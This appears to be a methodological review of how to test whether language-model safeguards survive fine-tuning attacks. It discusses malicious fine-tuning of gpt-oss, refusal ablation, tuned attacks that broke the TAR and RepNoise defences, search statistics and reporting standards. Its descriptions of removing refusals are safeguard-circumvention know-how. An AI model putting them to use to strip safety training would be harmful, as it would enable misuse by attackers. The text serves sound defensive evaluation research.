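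Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by assuming a strong attacker, with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful answers. One round of training cut refusals to nearly zero. They then trained the model on specialist tasks, giving it a web browser for biology and a browser and command line for cybersecurity.

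The trained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests, which was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. SecureBio, an outside organisation, helped run four further tests, on which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management. The team also trained it on another model's successful solutions and let it choose among several possible next actions, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that one badly chosen method explains the low scores, but all the methods started from similar data and fairly simple tools.

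Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training sets were small, and more elaborate tools might have helped. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Underestimating gpt-oss's capabilities affects the two main comparisons differently. The rival open models did not get the same malicious training, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous relative to them, and that comparison errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 has no such margin, because any missed capability in gpt-oss makes the result more reassuring than it should be.

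Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's estimate. They can download gpt-oss and attack it themselves, and a stronger result would show that the estimate was too low, but a weaker one would show little because few groups have comparable data or computing power. OpenAI published only a general description of its training and kept the maliciously trained weights private. This makes misuse harder, but it also stops others from checking whether the settings suited the model.

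### A test that others can rerun

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides code that measures a model's dangerous capabilities before and after removing its safeguards. It tunes the fine-tuning hyperparameters automatically because Qi and colleagues had shown that small changes could defeat defences such as TAR and RepNoise.

The toolkit estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

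effective capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests fulfilled

Most of the original Llama 3 models fulfilled fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions without safeguards fulfilled up to 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, going from 5% to 95% raises the product of accuracy and the share of requests fulfilled from 0.04 to 0.81. If a poorly tuned attack reached only 40%, the product would be 0.34, and the test would understate the danger by more than half.

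Even fine-tuning with well-chosen hyperparameters can underestimate how much help an attacker could get from a model. It typically lowered the Llama models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop that multiple-choice accuracy did not show. The toolkit's other method, refusal ablation, requires no training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing and removes it from the weights. This left answer quality almost unchanged, so an attacker might get more useful help from a model altered this way.

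Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap, the difference between a model's scores before and after the attack, widens as models get larger. Their hardware could not run the toolkit's attacks on their largest model, which has 405 billion weights. They fine-tuned a compressed version with separate code and could not try refusal ablation on it, so they may have underestimated the model's gap.

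Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the toolkit or add a stronger attack, which isn't possible with OpenAI's private training system. But the toolkit's standard attacks mainly remove refusals and do not teach new skills. A low score therefore can't rule out success by the better-funded attacker Wallace and colleagues considered, who would also train the model on specialist tasks and give it tools.

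## Which settings should a conclusion rest on?

A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know what the most damaging configuration could do. A company that wants to train a chatbot on its customer letters needs to know what its own settings will do. The answers can differ widely for the same model, because a model has no single level of vulnerability. It has a function h(c), the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning with configuration c, averaged over seeds. Researchers can reduce that function to a publishable result in at least four ways:

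| Rule | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed default | h(c₀) for one chosen configuration c₀ |
| Average | Σ π(c) · h(c), where π(c) is the share of users who choose c |
| Worst case | the highest h(c) among all configurations within a stated budget |
| Whole curve | h(c) at many points, for example at many lengths of training |

A fixed default takes the least work, and laboratories that use the same one can compare their results directly. A single run at the default is enough to show that benign fine-tuning can do serious harm, as the 16.1% result for Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca did. But a fixed default is a poor way to compare models, since settings that are severe for one may be mild for another. It is an even worse way to test safety against an adversary, who can pick other settings.

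The average is a suitable measure of accidental damage. A company that sells fine-tuning can look up which settings its customers choose, and the average then gives the expected harmfulness of a customer's model. For downloadable weights, the shares π(c) are mostly guesswork. An average can also hide one configuration that removes the safeguard completely, as the average over 28 adversaries did for TAR.

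The worst case is the natural basis for a decision to publish weights, since one successful attacker can share the altered model. The attacker's data and computing power must be limited in the analysis, because someone with unlimited amounts of both could train a harmful model from scratch. Even with these limits, a search over attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and the result may not distinguish between models. For example, all 21 models in TamperBench scored above 0.74 under their worst attack.

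A whole curve keeps the most information, and readers can apply their own budget to it. But a curve over training length varies only one part of h, with the learning rate, the data and everything else held fixed. Curves that cross also don't give a single ranking.

### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose two models have these harmfulness rates after fine-tuning for three different lengths. All the figures are invented.

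| Model (invented) | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 14% | 20% | 40% |

The safer model depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 500 steps | 10% | 20% | A |
| Average, if 50%, 40% and 10% of users choose the three lengths | 13% | 19% | A |
| Average, if a third of users choose each length | 28% | 25% | B |
| Worst case up to 500 steps | 10% | 20% | A |
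| Worst case up to 2,000 steps | 70% | 40% | B |

All of these rows are correct. They disagree because the models' ranking reverses somewhere between 500 and 2,000 steps, as the whole curve shows. A has the lower average as long as fewer than a quarter of users train for 2,000 steps. A company that caps its customers at 500 steps should prefer A, but a developer publishing the weights should prefer B, because many attackers can easily train for 2,000 steps.

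Researchers should choose the rule for selecting settings based on the intended use, and before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to find a rule under which the preferred model wins.

### Equal settings are not equal treatment

The learning rate that does the most damage to one model may barely affect another, so comparing two models at the same rate can mislead. The same problem arises between training methods, because LoRA typically needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues (2024) used identical hyperparameters for both methods, LoRA broke TAR more reliably than full fine-tuning. That result shows only which method did more damage at those settings. To learn which is more dangerous when well tuned, a researcher has to search for good settings for each.

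Giving each model the same number of trials is fairer but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work* (2019) that two methods can have different search ranges, and that years of experience may have narrowed the range for the more familiar one. An attack on a much-studied model such as Llama-2 benefits from such experience. One trial may also take far more computation for one method than for another.

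Unequal hyperparameter searches can still support a conclusion if the model searched less shows more harm. Suppose model A shows more harm after 10 trials than model B does after 40. Measurement error aside, A is more vulnerable, because further trials could only raise its worst case. If B had shown more harm, the difference could come from the model or from the extra trials.

Defences have hyperparameters too, and testing a badly tuned defence against a well-tuned attack says little about the method. Let d stand for the defence's settings. The defender wants the d that makes the attacker's best result as low as possible:

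min over d of [ max over c of h(d, c) ]

Computing this directly would take a full attack search for every candidate defence. To use less compute, Hossain and colleagues approximated it in TamperBench by tuning the defence against a single weakened attack, then searching again for attacks on the tuned defence. The second search matters most because the attacker acts after the defender.

The tuned Booster defence's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B comes from that second search, so the defence held against other versions of the weakened attack. The weakened attack allowed at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defence in the comparison, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. The conclusion about the tuned defence therefore depends on the attack's strength, even after both the defence and the attack have been tuned.

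### What a given number of trials can find

The simplest search to analyse is random search, in which the researcher draws each configuration independently from a fixed range. Let F(v) be the share of configurations in that range that score v or lower. The best of n trials scores v or lower only if all n do, so:

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The "best" configuration here is the most harmful one, because the search simulates an attacker. If 10% of configurations break a safeguard, five trials have a 59% chance of missing all of them (0.9⁵), and 40 trials have a 1.5% chance. If 1% of configurations break it, 40 trials still have a 67% chance of missing them all.

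By the same formula, if 40 random trials all fail to break the safeguard, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 7% of the range breaks it. That is weak protection, because if 7% of the range does break it, an adversary sampling from that range would succeed after about 14 trials on average.

Dodge and colleagues use the formula to plot the expected best score against the number of trials:

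E[best of n] = Σ v · (F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the observed scores, and F(v⁻) is the share of trials that score strictly below v. The researcher estimates F from trials already run, so the curve requires no further training. Dodge and colleagues tried it on two text classifiers, running 50 trials of each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets below about ten trials, and lower expected accuracy above that. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which classifier is better by running different numbers of trials. In a safety experiment, the same curve would show how quickly an attacker's expected best result improves with more attempts.

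The estimate tends to be too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. Suppose five trials give harmfulness scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The original formula puts the expected best of five at 0.63, because it amounts to drawing five scores with replacement, and a third of such draws leave out the 0.8. Tang and colleagues instead average the maximum over every set of n different trials. With B trials sorted from lowest to highest, their estimate is:

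Σ C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n) · v₍ⱼ₎

Here v₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest score and C(B, n) is the number of ways to choose n trials from B. For the five scores above, the formula gives 0.80. An estimate that is too low is a more serious problem when the score measures harmfulness than when it measures accuracy, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

A better formula can't make up for too few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search results for two classifiers. One sample suggested that the first classifier eventually overtakes the second, and the other that it never does. Resampling the trials, the usual way to put an error bar on such a curve, doesn't work well either. In the simulations of Tang and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by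 n = 20.

Lourie and colleagues construct confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, provided the trials are random and independent. They tentatively suggest grading the evidence in a comparison of two methods by how the bands relate over a substantial part of the curve. The evidence is weak if one band excludes the other method's estimate, fair if each band does, and strong if the bands don't overlap. In their example, 48 trials per model were enough for strong evidence at 80% confidence.

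These formulas don't apply directly to TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues call their 40 trials independent, but their search program uses earlier results to choose later configurations. Such a search may find a damaging configuration sooner, which suits a worst-case test, but random search is better for estimating the curve.

### Why the winner needs a second test

A search also introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose 40 configurations are all equally harmful, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 40 such errors is on average 2.16 standard deviations above zero, so the winning score overstates the truth by:

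2.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.065

With 10 configurations the excess would be about 0.046, and with 100 it would be about 0.075. The correction by Tang and colleagues doesn't remove this excess, because it estimates the expected maximum of the measured scores, which include measurement error.

Searching two models equally hard doesn't necessarily cancel the excess. If one model has 40 configurations that do about the same damage and the other has one that does far more damage than the rest, only the first model's score rises by 0.065. Two models with the same true worst case could then appear to differ by more than many gaps in published rankings.

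The remedy is to retest the highest-scoring checkpoint, but the right test depends on the source of the error. If the checkpoint scored high by chance on the test requests, it will score lower on a fresh set. If the training seed happened to produce an unusually harmful checkpoint, that checkpoint will still be more harmful on fresh requests, and only new training runs with different seeds will show that the configuration usually does less damage.

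An adversary can keep a lucky checkpoint, so a worst-case test may count it if the researcher includes the extra seeds in the budget. A claim about the configuration itself has to rest on the average over fresh seeds, and smaller differences require more seeds. It is sensible to rerun the top few configurations, not just the winner, because the most damaging one may have come second by bad luck. The researcher should then report the scores from the reruns.

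### Honest searches with opposite results

A careful search can still mislead if the result depends on the range searched. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left the Adam optimiser's other settings at their defaults, plain stochastic gradient descent outperformed Adam. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, the two performed about equally well.

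Statistical tests don't prevent this. The confidence intervals in both comparisons described only the variation within the chosen range. A safety researcher who searches only learning rates that are too low for an attack to work could run a hundred seeds and report a precise, statistically significant and misleading result.

Cooper and colleagues model the problem with an imaginary demon that can run any searches it likes within a time t, discard the inconvenient ones and show the rest to an observer. For a claim p, they call a procedure non-deceptive if:

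not (◇ₜ Bp and ◇ₜ B¬p)

◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about within time t, and Bp means that the observer concludes p. So the demon must not be able to make the observer conclude either the claim or its opposite at will. A well-meaning researcher can act like the demon without noticing. If each small sweep has a 20% probability of favouring the researcher's own defence by chance, there is a 67% probability that at least one of five sweeps will.

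They guard against this by splitting one large random search into groups and accepting a conclusion only if every group supports it. A safety team with 40 random trials per model could form four groups of ten and call model A safer only if A has the lower worst case in all four. This test is lenient because the same model would have the lower worst case in all four groups one time in eight even if the models were equally vulnerable.

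For their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version with 200 trials per optimiser. They drew 10,000 small subsets of the trials and recorded which conclusion the majority of each subset supported. In about 79% of the subsets, it was that gradient descent doesn't beat Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the threshold is 75% agreement, but a threshold of 80% would leave the question open.

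The guarantee holds only if the search ranges people might reasonably use are not too different from one another, a condition that matters a great deal for safety tests. Even then, the conclusions will be consistent but may still be false. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the recommendations, treats avoiding this kind of deception as no less important than reproducibility. RepNoise shows why both are needed, because its original test gave exactly the same number every time but missed the attacks that worked.

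Researchers should fix the search range, the number of trials and the stopping rule before the main experiment. The range can come from a pilot search. Cooper and colleagues moved their range for Adam's ε until performance began to fall, then fixed it for the main search. In a safety test, if the most harmful configuration lies at the edge of the range, the range is probably too narrow. The stopping rule should be the same for every model. Otherwise, a team may search an undefended model until it finds a harmful configuration, but stop early on the model it hopes is durable.

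### The attack has to fit the defence

Even a large, well-planned search can miss an attack that exploits how a particular defence works. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Zloczower and colleagues describe how defences against them repeatedly withstood a fixed attack and then failed when attackers adapted. They cite advice from Carlini and colleagues (2019) to plot an attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

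Qi and colleagues designed the gentler schedule that overcame TAR around the defence's unstable first steps, so it was an adapted attack. They generally recommend adapting attacks to the defence, because understanding how a defence works helps to find its weaknesses.

A general-purpose sweep could easily have missed that attack. The search space Hossain and colleagues list for TamperBench covers the learning rate, the number of steps and two schedules, but not the length of the warm-up. If TAR's good result in that benchmark depends partly on unstable first steps, more trials in the same space might never reveal that dependence.

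Adapted attacks can distort a ranking of defences, because the defence that attracts the most skilled attackers will look the worst. Running the same hyperparameter search against every defence gives a fairer comparison, but a defence claimed to be durable should also survive an attack designed for it. Zloczower and colleagues deliberately varied only the training length, so the one clear exception in their results, VAA on Zephyr, has not yet been tested against an attack designed for VAA.

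### When a full search costs too much

One objection is that few teams have the compute for all this. TamperBench used 320 training runs per model, and even so it skipped the hyperparameter search for its one attack that doesn't change the weights, because each run of that attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

However, the number of runs needed depends on the claim. Showing that a safeguard is fragile takes one successful attack and a few reruns to confirm it, so a team can start with the configurations most likely to work and stop when one does. Claiming that a safeguard is durable requires a broad search. A team that can't run one can make a narrower claim, such as that the safeguard withstands 500 steps of full fine-tuning at the learning rates tested.

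Saving checkpoints makes each run more informative. Zloczower and colleagues tested every run at 21 points, spaced closely at the start and more widely later, so their 84 runs gave 1,764 measurements. With checkpoints, nine runs per model for one attack (three learning rates with three seeds each) would show the effects of learning rate, training length and seed together. The learning-rate schedule has to suit this design, because an early checkpoint from a long run can differ from the final model of a short one. The two are much closer when the rate stays constant after a short warm-up.

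A team can also leave out settings that seem to matter little. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack, then 70 more with two more optimisers added to the search, and found no stronger attack. Using a larger set of harmful examples did raise the best score, from about 0.63 to about 0.7. In ordinary fine-tuning, Lourie and colleagues found weak evidence that leaving the number of epochs at its default worked better than tuning it, after accounting for the extra computation. These settings may still matter for some defences, so a short pilot should come first.

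Testing can also take less compute, because a hundred requests are enough to discard the configurations that do little damage. The remaining configurations need to be tested on a larger set of new requests anyway.

Finally, one set of random trials can serve several rules. The highest score estimates the worst case, and weighting the trials by how often users choose such settings gives the average. If the team also runs the default configuration and saves checkpoints, a single experiment provides the evidence for all four rules.

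## What should a report of such an experiment contain?

Readers can work out an average or a worst case only if the researchers publish the result of each trial. Most publishers of fine-tuned models disclose much less. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed 300 popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and read their model cards, the documents that describe a model and its training. In a random sample of about 200 cards, 65% listed the hyperparameters and 56% listed a seed. Only three gave results from more than one training run, and none of the 300 models had a card that stated how often training fails. Two publishers disclosed that they had released the best model from three seeds, so someone who repeats the training once should expect a worse model.

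### The items and the reasons for them

A fine-tuning safety experiment needs at least the following items. The last column gives a case in which each one mattered.

| Item | What a reader needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact starting checkpoint, data, hyperparameters, prompt template, code and software versions | RepNoise looked stronger when the attack code also trained on filler tokens |
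| Search | Range of each setting, number of trials, stopping rule | A longer warm-up, which TAR's makers had not tried, overcame the defence |
| All runs | The score of every run, including discarded ones | An average over 28 attacks hid the LoRA attacks that broke TAR |
| Seeds | Number of seeds and the result for each | Five seeds of one configuration gave harmfulness rates from 73% to 82% |
| General ability | Scores before the defence, after it and after the attack | TAR kept 55% on MMLU but fell from 74% to below 5% in school mathematics |
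| Judge and sampling | Judge, test requests, system prompt, temperature, answers per request | One checkpoint scored 16.1% with one judge and set of requests, and 5.2% with another |
| Training budget | The methods, steps and examples that the claim covers | TAR's makers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, then to 500 |

A report should state the model's numerical precision, a detail researchers can easily leave out. Fraser and colleagues loaded their models with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. They reported this setting, and they cite experiments suggesting that 2-bit models are less safe than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. However, they called their models instruction-tuned while linking to base models. A link to the exact weights would make clear which they used.

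The harmfulness rate also doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. One SORRY-Bench request asks for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The fine-tuned Llama model answered with a harmless remark about the economy, and the fine-tuned Mistral model answered with a string of abuse. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request. Google's Perspective tool, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, scored the two answers 0.04 and 0.90. Fraser and colleagues recommend grading the harm in each answer as well as counting answers. They admit that this is harder for other requests, such as one for attack code that may not work.

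They also recommend testing at every sampling setting a user can change, since published safety tests have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1. The number of answers per request matters because an adversary can keep asking. If a model fulfils a request on 20% of tries, at least one of ten tries will succeed 89% of the time. Larsen advises researchers who can collect only one answer per request to acknowledge an error rate of about 8%. This is how often, across all the temperatures tested, the verdict on one answer disagreed with the verdict from repeated sampling, so it applies to individual requests and not to the overall harmfulness rate.

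### Counting the runs that fail

Even a mean and a standard deviation can hide occasional failures. Choi and colleagues trained models to detect made-up answers, using 36 configurations with 59 runs each. One configuration had a mean score of 0.884, far above the 0.70 they required, yet 12 of its 59 runs scored below 0.70 and several scored close to chance.

They propose that publishers choose the required score and the number of runs in advance, then report how many runs missed it and an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of N runs fails, the bound ε is the solution of:

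(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true failure rate is higher than the bound. With δ = 10%, five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 37%. It takes 22 such runs to bring the bound below 10%.

The same method could work for defences if we count a failure whenever a fine-tuned model's harmfulness exceeds a preset limit. A defence that holds under five seeds could then still fail about one time in three. However, the bound covers only one configuration, so it can't replace a search over attacks, and it doesn't carry over to new data. BERT-base, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers, but failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues trained and tested it on dialogue.

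### Where existing checklists fall short

Machine-learning conferences already use reproducibility checklists to ask authors to describe a setup in enough detail for others to rerun it. The checklist Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 adds the range of each hyperparameter and the number of search trials. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, requires a measure of spread and a confidence interval alongside the main score.

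These lists suit papers whose authors want a high score, since a team that tunes its own method badly only hurts its own result. A team testing its own defence has the opposite incentive, because a badly tuned attack makes the defence look better. A safety report therefore needs evidence that the attack is strong, such as its effect on the undefended model and how much effort went into tuning it.

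Qi and colleagues (2024) add two requirements from computer security. The makers of a defence should state which changes to the model it is meant to withstand and test it with attacks designed specifically against it. Qi and colleagues also checked their implementations of RepNoise and TAR with the methods' makers. Anyone who retests another team's defence should do the same and report it, since otherwise a failure could be due to a mistake in the retest.

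### Two claims, rewritten

"This defence resists fine-tuning" leaves out almost every item in the table. For the Booster defence, the results that Hossain and colleagues obtained with TamperBench support a narrower claim:

With Booster's own settings tuned, the most harmful LoRA attack found on Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 on StrongREJECT when attacks were limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Full-strength LoRA attacks scored at least 0.82.

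The last sentence is essential because readers may otherwise assume that stronger attacks fail too. A full report would also give the spread across seeds and how much general ability the model loses from the defence and from the attack.

"Fine-tuning destroys safety" is too broad in the other direction. The Alpaca experiments from 2023 support this:

> One epoch of full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Each of the eight results comes from a single run, with GPT-4 judging the model's responses to 330 requests.

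This is still a serious finding about harmless data, but it doesn't extend to every model or dataset. Kim and colleagues measured almost no harm after training the same model on ORCA.

### When the provider controls the training

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's paid service, and its harmfulness rate fell. They used five seeds with Alpaca, and the fine-tuned models were safer than the original on average, though the results varied widely. But in 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca through OpenAI's service had made it much more harmful.

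The researchers suspect that OpenAI added safety measures, either during training or when the model answers. The service's log showed that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes checking one new model against its usage policies before making it available. Blocking models that fail this check would make the remaining ones look safer as a group, but it wouldn't explain why they were safer than the original. OpenAI may have mixed safety examples into the training data or filtered the answers, or GPT-4o-mini may react differently to this data. An outside researcher can't tell these explanations apart.

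Other differences complicate the comparison with the open models. The service capped the batch size at 32, so five epochs took 2,285 steps, twice as many as for Llama and Mistral. OpenAI also did not specify the training method. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the team's account for political campaigning, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes ten requests for political messages. The team dropped those requests for the rest of the experiment.

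The lower rate also hid some worse behaviour. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled few of the requests for hate speech, but after training on Dolly its answers included a threat to kill someone for voting. The researchers saw nothing like that from the original model.

OpenAI now explains some of its checks in *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers. According to the guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice. It blocks a model that fails too often in any category and tells the customer which categories the model failed. The guide does not give the pass thresholds or the test prompts, and it advises customers to run their own tests as well.

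Microsoft discloses that its service trains with LoRA. As of March 2025, Microsoft screened the training data and simulated conversations with the finished model to look for violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content.

A provider may also change its checks between two runs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the same data, seed and settings first produced a model that passed and later one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. This is only one anecdote, but it is a good reason to report the date of every run on a closed service.

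Experiments that rely on OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning will soon be impossible to repeat. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired. It will switch off fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers who study closed models should therefore keep the models' answers as well as the scores, so that others can score them with a new judge after the model is gone.

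### More models or more seeds?

Each GPT-4o-mini run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds on Alpaca, for about $87, but only one on Dolly, where five would have cost about $190. As a result, they can't tell how much the Dolly result depends on the seed.

A full search costs far more. TamperBench needed 6,720 runs to try 40 trials for each of 21 models under each of eight attacks, and its ninth attack had no search. At the two GPT-4o-mini prices, those 6,720 runs would cost between $117,000 and $255,000. This only gives a sense of scale, since Hossain and colleagues trained open models on a cluster that the Center for AI Safety provided.

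To save computation, the search on larger models ran 30 trials of only one or two attacks. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct still reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 or more. The smaller search was enough to show that these models are vulnerable, but if the attacks had failed, it would have been weak evidence of durability.

Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether single runs of five models are worth more than five runs of one. The answer depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher tests M models with K seeds each and wants the average effect of fine-tuning on models of that kind. If σₘ is the standard deviation between models and σₛ the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error is:

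√(σₘ²/M + σₛ²/(MK))

For a fixed number of runs, adding models always reduces the standard error of an average across models more than adding seeds does. If the standard deviation is 10 points between models (σₘ) and 4 between seeds (σₛ), five models with one seed each give a standard error of 4.8 points, while one model with five seeds gives 10.2. But for a claim about one particular model, only that model's runs help. With K seeds, the standard error is σₛ/√K, which is 4 points for one seed and 1.8 for five.

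Single runs also give no estimate of σₛ. A reasonable compromise is to run most models once and a few several times, then use those few to estimate σₛ for the rest. This assumes that the seed matters about equally for all the models, and the report should state that assumption.

### How much to disclose

The most harmful configuration found in a search shows how to remove a safeguard, so complete disclosure could help an attacker. Qi and colleagues published their code anyway. They argue that better evaluation makes models safer overall, and they could run their retest only because the RepNoise and TAR teams had released checkpoints and code. Hossain and colleagues released a toolkit that runs a set of attacks on a model from a single script. OpenAI, by contrast, published only a general description of the malicious fine-tuning it did on gpt-oss.

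Hiding the hyperparameters of attacks that only remove refusals protects very little, because ordinary settings already work. It would also stop others from finding mistakes such as the filler tokens in the RepNoise attack. Secrecy is easier to justify when the training teaches a model dangerous skills, because publishing the specialist data and the trained weights would save an attacker much of the work.

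Researchers can often publish what readers need to judge a claim without publishing everything an attacker would need. Publishing the search ranges, the number of trials, the scores of all runs and the training budget carries little risk. Researchers can share the harmful training data, the altered weights and perhaps the most damaging configuration privately with the defence's developers or an outside evaluator, who can then confirm the result. The report should list what was withheld, so that readers don't think the researchers forgot to test it.

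### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss shows what a developer may report about its own fine-tuning tests. Readers can see how strong an attack OpenAI assumed, but without the full configuration they can't tell whether the settings made full use of the attacker's budget.

Governments are also interested in these tests. Fraser and colleagues worked on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, although their recommendations are advice to researchers and reviewers, not rules for developers. Qi and colleagues cite draft guidance from 2024 in which NIST, the US standards agency, suggests durable safeguards as one possible way to manage the risks of open models.

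A government that relied on durable safeguards would need a definition of durability that developers can test. Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a required score and a tolerated failure rate for retrained models. A rule for safeguards might set an attack budget and a harmfulness limit, and require 90% confidence that no more than 10% of runs exceed the limit. That would take at least 22 runs for each attack configuration, and the regulator would still have to decide which configurations to include.
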